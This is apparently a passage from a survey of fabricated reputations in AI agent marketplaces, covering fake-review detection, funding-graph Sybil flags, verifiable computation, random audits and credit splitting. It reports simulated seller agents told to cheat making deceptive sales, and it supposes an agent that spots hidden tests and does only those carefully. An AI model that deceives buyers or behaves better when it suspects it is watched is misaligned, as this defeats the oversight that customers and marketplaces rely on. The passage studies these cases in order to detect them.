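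False claims about reputation had no visible effect in *BazaarBench* either. Of the 297 such claims in the 30-day markets, 282 reached other agents, and *BazaarBench* recorded no case in which the recipient acted on one. Agents could check these claims by looking up a trader's profile.

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, models acting as buyers chose between an honest listing and one with invented features, and they could not check the features. When the dishonest listing contained one invented feature, Gemma chose it 80% of the time and the other models almost always did. Even a careful buyer would prefer the longer list with no reason to doubt it, so these choices don't necessarily show gullibility.

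Buying agents respond strongly to ratings that appear to come from the platform. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents eight products at a time on a mock shopping site and randomly varied the ratings, number of reviews, prices, positions and badges to estimate how much each affected the choice. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, each additional star added 5.388 to a product's appeal, an "Overall Pick" badge added 1.897, and each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of reviews added 0.501.

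In this kind of model, a product's chance of being chosen is proportional to its weight, which is e raised to its appeal. If eight products are equal, each has a 12.5% chance. An extra tenth of a star multiplies one product's weight by e^0.539, or 1.71, and raises its chance to 1.71 / (1.71 + 7), or about 20%. Ten times as many reviews would instead raise it to 31%, and the badge to 49%.

Suppose Gemini had to choose between the translator from the earlier example and seven equal competitors on a platform that displayed the raw average rating. The twelve fake top ratings that cost about three cents on Base would raise the translator's average from 4.6 to 4.75 stars and its number of reviews from 20 to 32. According to these estimates, its chance of being hired would rise from 12.5% to about 29%. The estimates come from products such as toothpaste and staplers, so the effect on the choice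 of a translator could be quite different.

Buyer agents' response to ratings varies by model. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher and the products were otherwise identical, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 15% of the time and GPT-4o 72% of the time. Agents may also decide before they compare reputations. In *Magentic Marketplace*, they accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, so a seller might gain more from answering quickly than from better ratings.

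### How far do simulated results carry over?

A simulation can show what causes a behaviour, because researchers can rerun the same market with one thing changed. Wang and colleagues started each comparison from the same saved day, with the same inventories and trading histories. The difference between GPT-5.4's results with and without orders to cheat is therefore good evidence that the orders affected those results.

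How often agents cheat in a live market is much harder to predict because it depends heavily on the set-up. Lei and colleagues expected financial pressure to encourage deception, but when they let sellers communicate and introduced messages about debts, fees or a price war, deceptive sales fell from about 46 per run to between seven and ten. Either change may have caused the fall, and the exact numbers are uncertain because there were only five runs per condition.

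Results can also change when a company updates its model. Allouah and colleagues found that the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred products in the bottom row of the page, while the official release preferred the top row. Outside *BazaarBench*, most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are a poor guide to agents running on current models.

Simulated sellers also have no owners with money at stake. In a live market, an owner can rewrite the agent's prompt after a bad week, replace the model or personally write a false listing. How often agents cheat in a live market depends partly on how many owners want them to, and researchers can't learn that from a simulation in which they write the instructions themselves.

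## Which traces reveal a fabricated reputation?

In a live market, only owners can read the instructions they give their agents, so an investigator has to work from the records that accounts leave, such as registration times, purchases, ratings and transfers. A trace in these records is evidence of fabrication only if dishonest accounts leave it more often than honest ones. Every trace in the table below also has an innocent explanation.

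| Trace | Records needed | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many accounts appear within minutes | Registration times | A company sets up accounts for its customers |
| Buyers deal with only one seller | Purchases | The seller's existing customers followed it to the marketplace |
| Agents buy from each other in a loop | Purchases | Each sells something another one needs |
| One reviewer rates the same agent many times | Ratings | A regular customer rates every job |
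| Reviewers give identical scores and labels | Ratings | The work was good, or a program only records whether the agent responds |
| Reviewers have never paid anyone | Ratings and payments | The service was free, or they paid from another wallet |
| Accounts fall silent after rating | All activity of each account | People tried the marketplace once and left |
| Reviewers got their first money from the same wallet | Transfers between wallets | They use the same exchange or work for the same company |

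A marketplace has its own registrations, sales and ratings, but it needs a wallet's wider history to see who first funded the wallet or whether it stopped transacting. Anyone can look up that history on a public blockchain. Shopping sites keep comparable data private, and Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) note in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* that regulators and other outsiders usually can't get it to check claims about fake reviews.

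Bursts of new accounts are easy to find but common among honest users. On the day ERC-8004 opened on Ethereum, owners registered more than 13,000 agents. By mid-May, 446 bulk transactions had created 48% of the agents there, according to Xiong and colleagues. A rule based only on bursts would flag all of these agents.

Loops are also ambiguous. The translator might regularly buy price data from an agent that needs translations. Almost equal spending in both directions would be more suspicious, because two honest businesses seldom buy exactly as much from each other as they sell to each other. A loop through three or more agents is harder to spot because no two of them trade in both directions.

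RNWY's *9 Wallets, 19,792 Flags* (2026) gives the thresholds that this vendor uses to flag reviewers:

- The reviewer rated more than 50 agents in one day.
- The reviewer rated at least 100 agents and almost never returned to one.
- The reviewer gave nearly identical scores in at least 30 reviews.
- At least three wallets that reviewed the same agent received money from the same source.

No human evaluates 50 agents in a day, which is RNWY's reason for the first threshold, but reviewers in an agent marketplace don't have to be human. By 4 April 2026, one wallet had left 32,677 reviews of 19,246 agents. Even if it started when the registry opened, it averaged about 290 new agents a day, so a script must have posted the reviews. A legitimate script that tests whether agents respond would leave the same trace.

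RNWY also deducts up to 25 points from an agent's trust score if many of its reviewers have flags. This discourages owners from buying fake reviews, but it also lowers the scores of agents that a monitoring program happened to visit. A rival could lower an agent's score by posting obviously fake praise for it. RNWY doesn't report how often its flags are right.

### Tracing reviewers to a common funder

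A new wallet usually needs some of the blockchain's own currency before it can post a review, because it has to pay the network fee. Someone has to send it that money, and the transfer stays on the ledger. Xiong and colleagues used these transfers to build a funding graph:

1. For each reviewer, they found the wallet that first sent it the chain's own currency, and drew an arrow from that wallet to the reviewer.
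2. They followed the arrows back to a common root. If A first funded B and B first funded C, then B and C both belong to A's tree.
3. They treated the same address on different chains as one wallet. If A first funded one reviewer on Ethereum and another on Base, they placed both in the same candidate campaign.
4. They left out first funders that were smart contracts, on the grounds that many unrelated people may use the same contract.

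Reviewers who share a funding root get the Sybil flag, even if they rated different agents or gave different scores. RNWY's common-funder rule also requires the wallets to have reviewed the same agent.

### Three statistics for a group's ratings

Shared funding suggests that one principal may control several reviewers, but it doesn't show what they did. Xiong and colleagues therefore measured how some of the groups rated. For a group that wrote N feedback records about A different agents, they define

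fan-out = A / N.

Fan-out is close to 1 if the group keeps moving to new agents and close to 0 if it keeps returning to a few. If P is the number of different reviewer–agent pairs in those records, then

repeated-feedback share = 1 − P / N.

This is 0 if no reviewer ever rated the same agent twice, and it rises as reviewers repeat themselves.

The third statistic measures how varied the scores are. If p is the share of records with a given score, the entropy H is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over all scores, and the effective number of score values is 2^H. A group that uses four scores equally often has an entropy of 2 and an effective number of 4. If almost all its records have the same score, the effective number is close to 1. The same formula can also be used to calculate the effective number of label combinations.

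The nine Ethereum reviewers with a common funder wrote 90 records about three agents, a fan-out of 3/90, or 0.033. The study's repeated-feedback share of 0.70 for this group means that the records cover 90 × (1 − 0.70) = 27 distinct reviewer-agent pairs. This is the maximum for nine reviewers and three agents, so every reviewer must have rated all three agents, on average more than three times each.

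The table compares this group with the study's other two examples. Its repeated-feedback share and effective number of scores for Base follow from the study's description of what the wallets did.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 9 | 20 | 80 |
| Feedback records | 90 | 21,863 | 800 |
| Agents rated | 3 | 312 | not reported |
| Fan-out | 0.033 | 0.014 | between 0.0125 and 1 |
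| Repeated-feedback share | 0.70 | 0.873 | 0 |
| Effective number of scores | 1.7 | 3.6 | 1 |
| Effective number of label combinations | 17.9 | 6.0 | below 6.0 |

The group on BNB Smart Chain repeated its feedback even more than the one on Ethereum. Its share of repeated feedback implies about 2,780 reviewer–agent pairs, with almost eight ratings per pair.

By contrast, each of the 80 Base wallets gave ten agents one rating of 100, so no wallet-agent pair occurs twice. Xiong and colleagues call this a queue sweep, meaning that a group moves across many agents and seldom returns to one. But they don't report how many different agents the wallets rated, so the fan-out could be anywhere from 10/800 (0.0125), if all the wallets rated the same ten agents, to 800/800 (1), if no two rated the same agent. The lowest possible value is even lower than the Ethereum group's fan-out.

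The best evidence that one script controlled the Base wallets is the order of their transactions. Xiong and colleagues found the same sequence in 56 of the 80 wallets: exactly eight transactions, then ten ratings in a row, then nothing. Independent customers would be very unlikely to share this pattern.

Simple thresholds would miss both smaller groups. The Ethereum reviewers wrote an average of ten ratings each and the Base wallets exactly ten, well below RNWY's limits for speed, breadth and identical scores. Only the common-funder rule could catch them, and on Base it would have to trace the funds through a smart contract. A search for identical labels would also have missed the Ethereum group, which used many different labels.

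### Honest reviewers can produce the same numbers

Suppose the importer's agent hires the translator 30 times and rates every job. Its fan-out is 1/30, or 0.033, the same as in the Ethereum group, and its repeated-feedback share is 0.97.

A monitoring program can look like either kind of manipulation, depending on how long it runs. If it checks 1,000 agents once, it has a fan-out of 1 and no repeated feedback, which looks like a sweep. If it checks them once a day for 30 days, its fan-out falls to 1,000/30,000, or 0.033, and its repeated-feedback share rises to 0.97. It then seems to be targeting the same agents repeatedly, although it still treats them all alike.

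Identical scores are weak evidence of fabrication wherever honest customers usually give top marks. The translator has 18 five-star ratings and two one-star ratings, which give an effective number of distinct scores of 1.4. By this measure, its honest customers' scores vary less than those of the nine suspicious wallets on Ethereum.

Shared funding can also link unrelated reviewers. A cryptocurrency exchange typically pays withdrawals from a few wallets, so thousands of strangers can have the same first funder. The study excludes smart contracts, but exchanges usually use ordinary wallets for withdrawals, and the paper describes no separate exclusion for them. Ling and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only unusual funders as a link.

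Tracing money through several transfers makes the problem worse. If someone withdraws money from an exchange and sends a little to a friend's new wallet, that wallet also becomes part of the exchange's tree.

Platforms that fund their customers' wallets create similar links. Xiong and colleagues allow for such platforms, as with Nookplot, when they study who registers agents. For reviewers, the only allowance they describe is excluding smart contracts, so a platform that funds its customers from an ordinary wallet is still flagged. The same exclusion kept the 80 Base wallets from being flagged. The researchers found them by tracing who had started the funding transactions, which they could do for 155 of the 157 reviewers with contract funding.

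The flag may mislead when the reviewers are automated monitors. A company might run honest checks from 20 wallets and fund them all from one account. The flag would correctly identify that one principal controls these reviewers, and a scoring rule should probably count them as one, but their ratings aren't false.

### How reliable is the funding graph?

Xiong and colleagues had no set of reviewers whom they knew to be real or fake, so nobody can calculate how often the funding graph is wrong. This matters a great deal for Base, where it flagged 90.6% of reviewers. Suppose that it catches every fake reviewer and also flags a share f of honest ones. If s is the share of all reviewers with a flag, the true share of fake reviewers is

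(s − f) / (1 − f).

If the graph never flags an honest reviewer, 90.6% of the reviewers on Base are fake. If it flags half of the honest reviewers, the fake share is 81%. That share falls to 53% if it flags 80% of them, and to only 6% if it flags 90%. Applying the same rule to random wallets that have never reviewed an agent could narrow this range. If most of those wallets also shared a funding root, the flag would be very weak evidence that a reviewer is fake.

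The behaviour of the groups supports the flag, but only for a small part of what it covers. Xiong and colleagues write that the largest groups showed similar regularities, but they give detailed statistics for only two groups that the basic rule had flagged. Together, these two contain 29 of the roughly 3,280 flagged reviewers and about 15% of the flagged records. Neither is on Base, which has almost four fifths of the flagged feedback. The one example from Base is the group that the basic rule missed.

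Some of the study's results also depend heavily on which records it includes. For Base, Xiong and colleagues have published two figures for the median effect of flagged feedback on agents' scores: −9.0 points across 2,099 agents and −0.2 points across 2,677.

### When cheating is rare, most flags are wrong

Even a detector with a known and low error rate can accuse mostly honest people. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 sellers and a detector that catches 80% of cheats and wrongly flags 2% of honest sellers. The share of flags that are right depends on how many sellers cheat:

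| Sellers who cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest sellers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 800 | 180 | 82% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,000 | 100 | 98% |

If only 1% of sellers cheat, the detector flags more than two honest sellers for every cheat. The same software could therefore work well in an open registry full of fabricated feedback but do harm in a marketplace that screens its sellers.

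Requiring two traces would help if they were independent. In the 1% case, two such detectors would both flag 64% of cheats, or 64 sellers, but only 0.04% of honest sellers, or about four. The share of flags that are correct would rise from 29% to 94%. But innocent causes tend to produce several traces at once. A platform that sets up wallets for its customers may create them in a burst, fund them from one account and give them the same review template. For those customers, a second or third trace adds little evidence of cheating.

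Tests on artificial data can hide this problem. *Online Deception Detection Refueled by Real World Data Collection* (2017) cites a detector by Fayazi and colleagues that scored 0.96 on data with equal numbers of deceptive and honest cases, but only 0.77 when the numbers were unequal. The score is the probability that the detector ranks a random deceptive case above a random honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. Changing the proportions alone wouldn't affect this score, so the detector or the kinds of cases must also have differed. Even so, the result on balanced data was a poor guide to performance on unbalanced data.

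### Fake stars on GitHub

Researchers have tested detectors against outside evidence on older platforms. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, looked for accounts that sell stars, the public bookmarks that GitHub users give to software projects. Developers often treat a project's number of stars as a sign of quality. The researchers' tool, StarScout, searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns:

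- **Low activity.** An account gives one star, does at most one other thing in the same project on the same day, and never does anything else.
- **Lockstep.** At least 50 accounts and 10 projects form a group in which each project gets stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days.

StarScout found about six million suspicious stars in 26,254 projects. Many popular projects had a few of them, and He and colleagues infer that star sellers add these as camouflage. To find projects that had benefited, the researchers kept only those with at least one month in which more than 50 stars, and more than half of that month's total, were suspicious. Suspicious stars also had to exceed 10% of all the project's stars. This left 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts.

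To see how much StarScout misses, He and colleagues tested it on a known malware campaign with 847 projects and 15,672 accounts. StarScout found 688 of the projects (81%) and 11,903 of the accounts (76%). These figures may be too favourable, because the campaign list included only projects with more than 50 stars from suspicious accounts, and StarScout ignores projects with fewer than 50 such stars.

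The researchers couldn't measure false alarms directly because nobody knows which of the other stars are real. Instead, they checked how many flagged projects and accounts had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025 and compared the results with a random sample.

| | Projects deleted | Accounts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Low activity alone | 14.4% | 19.2% |
| Low activity and the further test | 79.4% | 72.3% |
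| Lockstep alone | 82.0% | 23.0% |
| Lockstep and the further test | 90.7% | 48.8% |

Accounts that give one star and then become inactive are weak evidence about a project on their own, presumably because many real people also try GitHub once and leave. But a project is much more likely to disappear if such accounts gave most of the stars it received in one month, which is good evidence that the further test of checking their monthly share matters.

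Deletion doesn't prove the stars were fake, though. He and colleagues think most of the deleted projects were malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and GitHub could have removed those without looking at their stars. They say StarScout's evidence isn't enough to punish anyone and that a platform would usually need private data such as IP addresses. Even if 99% of StarScout's flags were right, about 180 projects would be flagged by mistake.

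StarScout's thresholds wouldn't work in the open agent registries. The Ethereum group had nine reviewers and three agents, far below the 50 accounts and 10 projects that the lockstep rule requires. A star seller has to deliver many stars to change a project's standing, but one top rating is often enough to bring an agent's average to 90.

### Fake reviews and sales in online shops

Researchers have better evidence about fake reviews on Amazon because they could watch sellers recruit paid reviewers in private online groups. Research assistants joined these groups and recorded which products had sellers offering to pay for reviews. The researchers then looked for traces that distinguished these products from others.

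The most useful trace was the network of products linked by shared reviewers. In *Detecting Fake Review Buyers Using Network Structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) could identify products with fake reviews from clusters in this network, even without giving the software examples of known cheaters. Sellers who recruit from the same pool of paid reviewers share many of them, whereas unrelated products seldom have so many customers in common.

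The team later applied the method to Amazon's whole home and kitchen category, with 65,000 products and 11 million reviews. According to UCLA Anderson Review, it flagged about 1,500 products, or 2.3%, and the researchers used their model to confirm that a large share of these probably had bought reviews. This evidence is weaker than the original because the researchers relied on their own model and had not seen the sellers recruit reviewers.

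A study of merchants on Alibaba's marketplaces who pay people to place fake orders, a practice known as brushing, suggests that detection can be much worse in practice. Quartz's *Fake reviewers are gaming Alibaba’s algorithms so badly* reports that Alibaba had detected and penalised only 2.2% of the 11,000 merchants in the study. In Digital Commerce 360, Xu, one of the researchers, gives the same percentage for 4,000 merchants, so the sample size is uncertain. Xu adds that half of the merchants with fake orders had opened their shops less than 18 months earlier. But a shop's age is a poor reason to accuse it, because honest shops can be new too.

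Xu later worked on detecting brushing for Alibaba. He says in a William & Mary article that Alibaba's models can reportedly identify nearly 99% of fake transactions. The article cites no test for this figure. The figure doesn't necessarily contradict the 2.2%, because Alibaba may have improved its models over time, and it may recognise many fake transactions without penalising the merchants.

### Which traces are costly to imitate?

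Operators adapt once they learn what a detector looks for, so a trace stays useful only if it is hard or expensive to avoid. Review text is easy to imitate. Hollenbeck explains in Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews?* that software that looks for signs of fakery in the text often works badly because people who write fake reviews have a strong incentive to make them look authentic.

An account's own behaviour isn't much harder to imitate. On GitHub, accounts in lockstep groups stayed active for about as long as ordinary ones, and about 15% of the accounts in fake-star campaigns had a realistic mix of activities. *Graph Learning for Fake Review Detection* describes a study by Kaghazgaran and colleagues in which review manipulators behaved almost like regular users but had noticeably different connections to other accounts.

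Connections to unrelated buyers are harder to fake because an operator controls only one side of them. It can make its own accounts trade with and praise one another as much as it likes, but *AgentValve* points out that creating more fake identities doesn't increase the trust that honest agents extend to the group. To get a connection to an established, unrelated buyer, the operator has to persuade that buyer or do useful work for it.

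A payment is also more convincing if there is proof that the money went to an unrelated party and didn't come back. Someone who buys from independent sellers to make an account look normal has to pay the full price, not just the fees.

A fabricated reputation can be easier to detect when it has to be built quickly. He and colleagues argue that sellers of fake stars can't easily avoid suspicion because they promise quick delivery, which forces them to use new accounts or make old ones act together. An owner who fabricates reviews for its own agent has no such deadline and can spread them over months. Requiring reviewers to have a long and varied history would at least delay that owner, but it would also exclude the honest first-time buyers whose ratings a new marketplace needs most.

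## How can a marketplace check that work was done and who did it?

To avoid shutting out first-time buyers, a marketplace can ask for evidence about the job instead of the reviewer's past. Each kind of evidence in the table supports a different conclusion, and the stronger kinds usually cost more.

| Evidence | What it shows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Payment record | Money moved from one address to another | A network fee |
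| Task link | Someone sent the agent a request | Almost nothing |
| Escrow release | The evaluator approved the work | The evaluator's time |
| Re-execution | Running the job again gives the same result | A second run |
| Hardware attestation | A particular program ran on a genuine chip | Special hardware and a slower run |
| Cryptographic proof | Someone carried out an exactly specified computation | Often far more computing than the job itself |

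### Records of the transaction

Reviewers can enter a payment number or a task link, which identifies the request or the tool the customer used. Neither proves much as long as nobody checks the entries. Software could look up the payment, but Xiong and colleagues couldn't always match payments to agents, because several agents can share a receiving wallet.

A receipt signed by the seller would be harder for a stranger to fake. But Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, a preprint on checking AI services, that such a receipt is a statement by the party under suspicion.

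An escrow release is better evidence than a payment if the evaluator is independent and checked the result. Chishti and colleagues suggest assigning evaluators at random and having others repeat the check on important jobs, so that a seller can't count on a friendly evaluator.

### Checking the computation

The simplest way to check a computation is to repeat it. Repeating a language model's run exactly is hard, because the model usually picks its words partly at random and processors can round sums differently depending on the order in which they add. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that removes these differences, so that a second run must match the first bit for bit. The system accepts results by default and repeats a run only if someone challenges it, so it usually needs little more computation than a single run. If the results differ, the operator pays a penalty.

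Rerunning work when someone objects to it helps only if the customer has a reason to object, and an owner who hires their own agent through a second account has none. The checker also needs the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the full input and the random choices, which Song notes customers of closed commercial models never have. Even an honest agent may get different results if it searches the web again an hour later.

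Hardware attestation lets a marketplace check a run without repeating it. The provider runs the program in a sealed part of a processor, and the chip signs a statement of what it loaded. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) cites systems in which this took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as an ordinary run, but those figures are for two small, old image-recognition models. The customer also has to trust the chip maker's keys and software.

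A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The provider then writes the model's computation as a large system of equations and proves that they hold for those weights, the customer's input and the delivered output. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that anyone can check the proof within seconds, but producing it takes much longer. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models work with.

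*DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer this way would take about 18 days. The estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, but newer systems prove a whole answer at once. One of them, DeepProve, proves 174 tokens a minute, though for a model about a hundredth the size of the one in the estimate. The fastest result that Xia and colleagues list is 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights, but it comes from a vendor's blog post without peer review.

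Lighter methods are faster but provide less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a full record of the computation in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same kind of model. But the method assumes that a different computation would leave detectably different values inside the network. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports a method that adds about 1% to the running time of a 13-billion-weight model in a ten-second run.

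A marketplace could also demand full proofs for only some jobs. If it proves a share α of them, the average cost per job is

α × (cost of a proof) + (1 − α) × (cost of an ordinary run).

According to Song, FlashProve, the most efficient full-proof system in the preprint's comparison, takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an eight-GPU server takes to read the same prompt. If a proof costs 80 times as much as an ordinary run, proving one job in a hundred raises the average cost per job to 0.01 × 80 + 0.99 = 1.79 times the original.

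### A proven job can still be worthless

None of this evidence shows that an independent party benefited. An owner who acts as buyer, seller and evaluator could run the agent on a sealed chip and attach a valid proof, and all the evidence would be genuine even though the agent had contributed nothing.

Song argues that reconstructing a valid record afterwards takes no less computing than running the model honestly, so the proof would at least force the owner to do the work. But if the computing for a translation costs a few cents, doing the work adds little to the $1 commission on a $20 job.

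Even when the customer is real, the proof doesn't show that the work was good. The right model can run exactly as promised and still mistranslate a clause. Song's proofs also don't verify that information from outside tools is true, so an agent that reports prices could receive a wrong price and still prove that it processed it as promised.

A proof of computation shows that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, but not whose machine ran it, because anyone who receives a proof can forward it. An agent that resold another agent's translation could pass on the proof too. The customer would notice only if the agent had registered a fingerprint of its own model and the proof contained a different one.

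### Random audits and hidden tests

Someone has to look at the work to judge its quality. A marketplace can run random audits, in which an expert re-examines some finished jobs, or post hidden tests, which are jobs with known answers, from an ordinary-looking account. Either way, the marketplace infers the quality of other jobs from the few it checks.

If an agent does a share σ of its jobs badly, and the expert recognises every bad one, the chance that k random checks find at least one is

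1 − (1 − σ)^k.

If 5% of the translator's work is bad, 59 checks have a 1 − 0.95^59 = 95% chance of finding some of it. So if 59 checks find nothing wrong, the marketplace can be fairly confident that less than 5% is bad. To be equally confident that less than 1% is bad, it needs 299 checks that find nothing wrong.

These numbers barely depend on how many jobs the agent has done, as long as there are many more jobs than checks. Audits are therefore practical for a busy agent, because a marketplace that checks 1% of jobs reaches the 59 checks it needs after 5,900 jobs. For an agent with 20 jobs, it would have to check nearly all of them.

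Self-dealing can make a random audit misleading. If the translator's owner uses another account to buy 1,000 easy jobs from it, and real customers buy 20, then 59 random checks will include only about one real customer's job on average. The audit would correctly find that nearly all the work was good, but most of that work was for the owner.

The calculation also fails if the agent can tell a test from a real job, for example because the test comes from an account with no history or uses a document the agent has seen before. If the agent recognises nine out of ten tests and does those carefully, the chance that each test catches it falls from 5% to 0.5%. The chance that at least one of 59 tests catches it is then 1 − 0.995^59, or 26%.

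Audits of finished work avoid this problem because the agent has to deliver before anyone chooses which jobs to check. Song's system applies the same idea within a single answer. The provider commits to its record of the computation, and a calculation on that commitment then selects the parts to check. A dishonest provider could still make new commitments until the selection misses the bad parts, so Song assumes up to 2^64 attempts. To keep the chance of success below 2^−40, the system makes 105 checks in each of three groups, instead of the 40 that would be enough against a single attempt.

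Even this only limits how much computation a provider can skip. With Song's default settings, a provider could leave out just under half of the computation on every answer and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 691 checks per group and raises the proof's overhead to about 6.6 times the default.

Another practical drawback of auditing finished jobs is that the auditor has to read the customer's documents. An importer, for example, may not want a stranger to see its supplier contracts. Chishti and colleagues raise the same problem for private code.

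### Paying reviewers when nobody can check the work

For some work, even an expert can't establish the right answer. Business advice may take years to prove right or wrong, and two good translators may disagree about tone. A marketplace then has to rely on opinions alone, but it can try to pay reviewers so that they earn the most by being honest.

Paying reviewers whenever they agree can reward dishonest reviews. Suppose 90% of translations are good and each reviewer judges correctly 80% of the time. A reviewer who thinks a translation is bad should still expect a 62% chance that the next reviewer will call it good, because most translations are good and the first reviewer may be wrong. The first reviewer would therefore expect to earn more by saying "good" than by giving an honest opinion.

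Peer prediction corrects for this by paying reviewers according to how well their reports predict other reviewers' reports. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) credits the method to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser. In this example it works as follows:

1. The platform turns the first reviewer's report into a forecast. After "good", it expects the second reviewer to say "good" with a probability of 78%, and after "bad", with a probability of 62%.
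2. The second reviewer reports without seeing the first report.
3. The platform pays the first reviewer $1 minus the square of the forecast's error. If the forecast was 78% and the second reviewer says "good", the error is 0.22 and the payment is about 95 cents.

If the second reviewer is honest, the first can expect these payments:

| First reviewer's real opinion | Reports "good" | Reports "bad" |
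|---|---|---|
| Good | $0.83 | $0.80 |
| Bad | $0.73 | $0.76 |

In both cases, a reviewer earns slightly more by being honest, even though nobody ever finds out whether the translation was good. But for this to work, the platform has to know how common good work is and how accurate reviewers are, and the reviewers have to share those beliefs.

The method fails when reviewers coordinate. If all of them always say "good", each earns 95 cents, compared with an average of 81 cents if all are honest. A reviewer who reports "bad" while the others say "good" gets only 85 cents, so no one gains by deviating. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the same problem in academic publishing, where reviewers who reject every paper can earn at least as much as honest ones. *TrueReview* (2016) explains that no payment rule can make honesty the best choice whatever others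 do, because reviewers could all agree to review a paper as if it were a different one, and their reports would still match.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* offers a partial remedy, a modified payment under which reviewers earn more when they all report honestly than under any other stable pattern of reports. This gives independent reviewers a reason to settle on honesty. It would do less against a principal who runs many reviewing accounts, because that principal doesn't need to negotiate with anyone and may care more about the agent's score than about the reviewers' pay. An honest critic would also lose money in a registry where most reviewers praise everything.

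Reviewers gain much less from coordinating when some reviews are checked against a trusted evaluator. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied a simple scheme that sometimes pays reviewers based on their agreement with such an evaluator and otherwise pays them a fixed amount. They showed that it gives stronger incentives than many peer-prediction schemes and needs fewer trusted checks.

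In the translation example, the platform could use the same payment formula but forecast the verdict of an evaluator who is always right. An honest reviewer would then earn about 93 cents on average, and one who always says "good" would earn about 90, no matter what other reviewers do. The difference is only two cents per checked review. If the evaluator checks one review in ten, the average difference shrinks to a fifth of a cent per review, so the platform would have to pay much more for the reviews it checks.

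Language models can compare written answers in a similar way. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), one model predicts a second model's answer with and without seeing a third model's answer, to measure how much the third answer helps. A marketplace could apply this to written reviews, but reviewers that run on the same model may share mistakes, so their reviews could predict each other well even when they are wrong.

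### Dividing the credit in a team

When several agents work on a job, the marketplace also has to decide how much credit each one deserves. An agent's marginal contribution is the value a team gains when the agent joins, which depends on who is already there. Suppose a customer would pay $12 for a translated contract, $20 if a second agent has also checked the legal terms, and nothing for the checker alone. The checker's marginal contribution is $8 if the translator is already on the team and zero otherwise.

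| Order of joining | Translator adds | Checker adds |
|---|---|---|
| Translator, then checker | $12 | $8 |
| Checker, then translator | $20 | $0 |
| Average | $16 | $4 |

The averages in the last row are the agents' Shapley values. In general, an agent's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders in which the team could form:

φ = (1 / n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [value with the agent − value just before it joins].

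The values always add up to what the whole team is worth, here $20. A marketplace could use them to divide money or reputation points.

A member who adds no value to the team gets no share. If the team takes on a "coordinator" that merely forwards messages, the agents can join in six orders instead of two. In every order, the team's value stays the same when the coordinator joins, so the coordinator's average contribution is zero. The other two agents keep their $16 and $4.

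### One agent posing as two

This protection against useless members doesn't stop an owner from splitting one useful agent into several. Suppose a contract translation job is worth 100 units and needs both agent A and agent B. Whichever joins second adds all 100 units, so each has a Shapley value of 50. Now B's owner registers B as two agents, one to translate the odd-numbered clauses and one to translate the even-numbered ones. A partial translation is worth nothing to the customer, so the job now needs all three agents. Each joins last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 33.3 units. B's owner now collects 66.7 units for the same work, and A's share falls from 50 to 33.3.

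With k identities, the owner collects 100 × k / (k + 1), which is 75 for three identities and 90 for nine. The method gives each new identity credit because the job would fail without it.

Other ways of dividing the credit have the same weakness. *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) uses this kind of split to prove that no rule can pay out all the value, pay equally important agents equally and remove the incentive to split. If the total value is 100, a rule with the first two properties must give two essential agents 50 each and three essential agents 33.3 each, so one of the two agents can raise its total from 50 to 66.7 by splitting into two essential agents.

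But splitting doesn't increase the total share in every job. In an example from *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014), a group needs a total weight of 6, and two players have a weight of 5 each. Each needs the other, so each has a half share. If one of them splits into five parts of weight 1, the five together get only a sixth, because the other player needs just one of them. Splitting increases the total share when every part is essential and reduces it when the parts can replace one another.

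Yokoo and colleagues also considered giving credit to skills instead of agents. An owner then gains nothing by spreading its skills over several accounts, but it may gain by hiding a skill. Suppose a job needs a translator and either of two glossaries, and one agent holds both glossaries. Each glossary gets a sixth of the credit because the other could replace it, so the agent gets a third. If the agent hides one glossary, the other becomes essential and the agent gets half the credit.

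Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, instead group contributions that appear to belong together and divide the credit among the groups. They studied sellers of training data who submit copies or near-copies under several names. In tests on artificial data, such sellers collected 1.74 times their honest share under the ordinary Shapley value and 0.96 times under the new method. But a marketplace can't use similarity to detect an owner who splits its work into parts that don't overlap, like the odd and even clauses. To detect that, it needs evidence that links the accounts, such as shared funding or identity checks.

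### Credit in teams of language models

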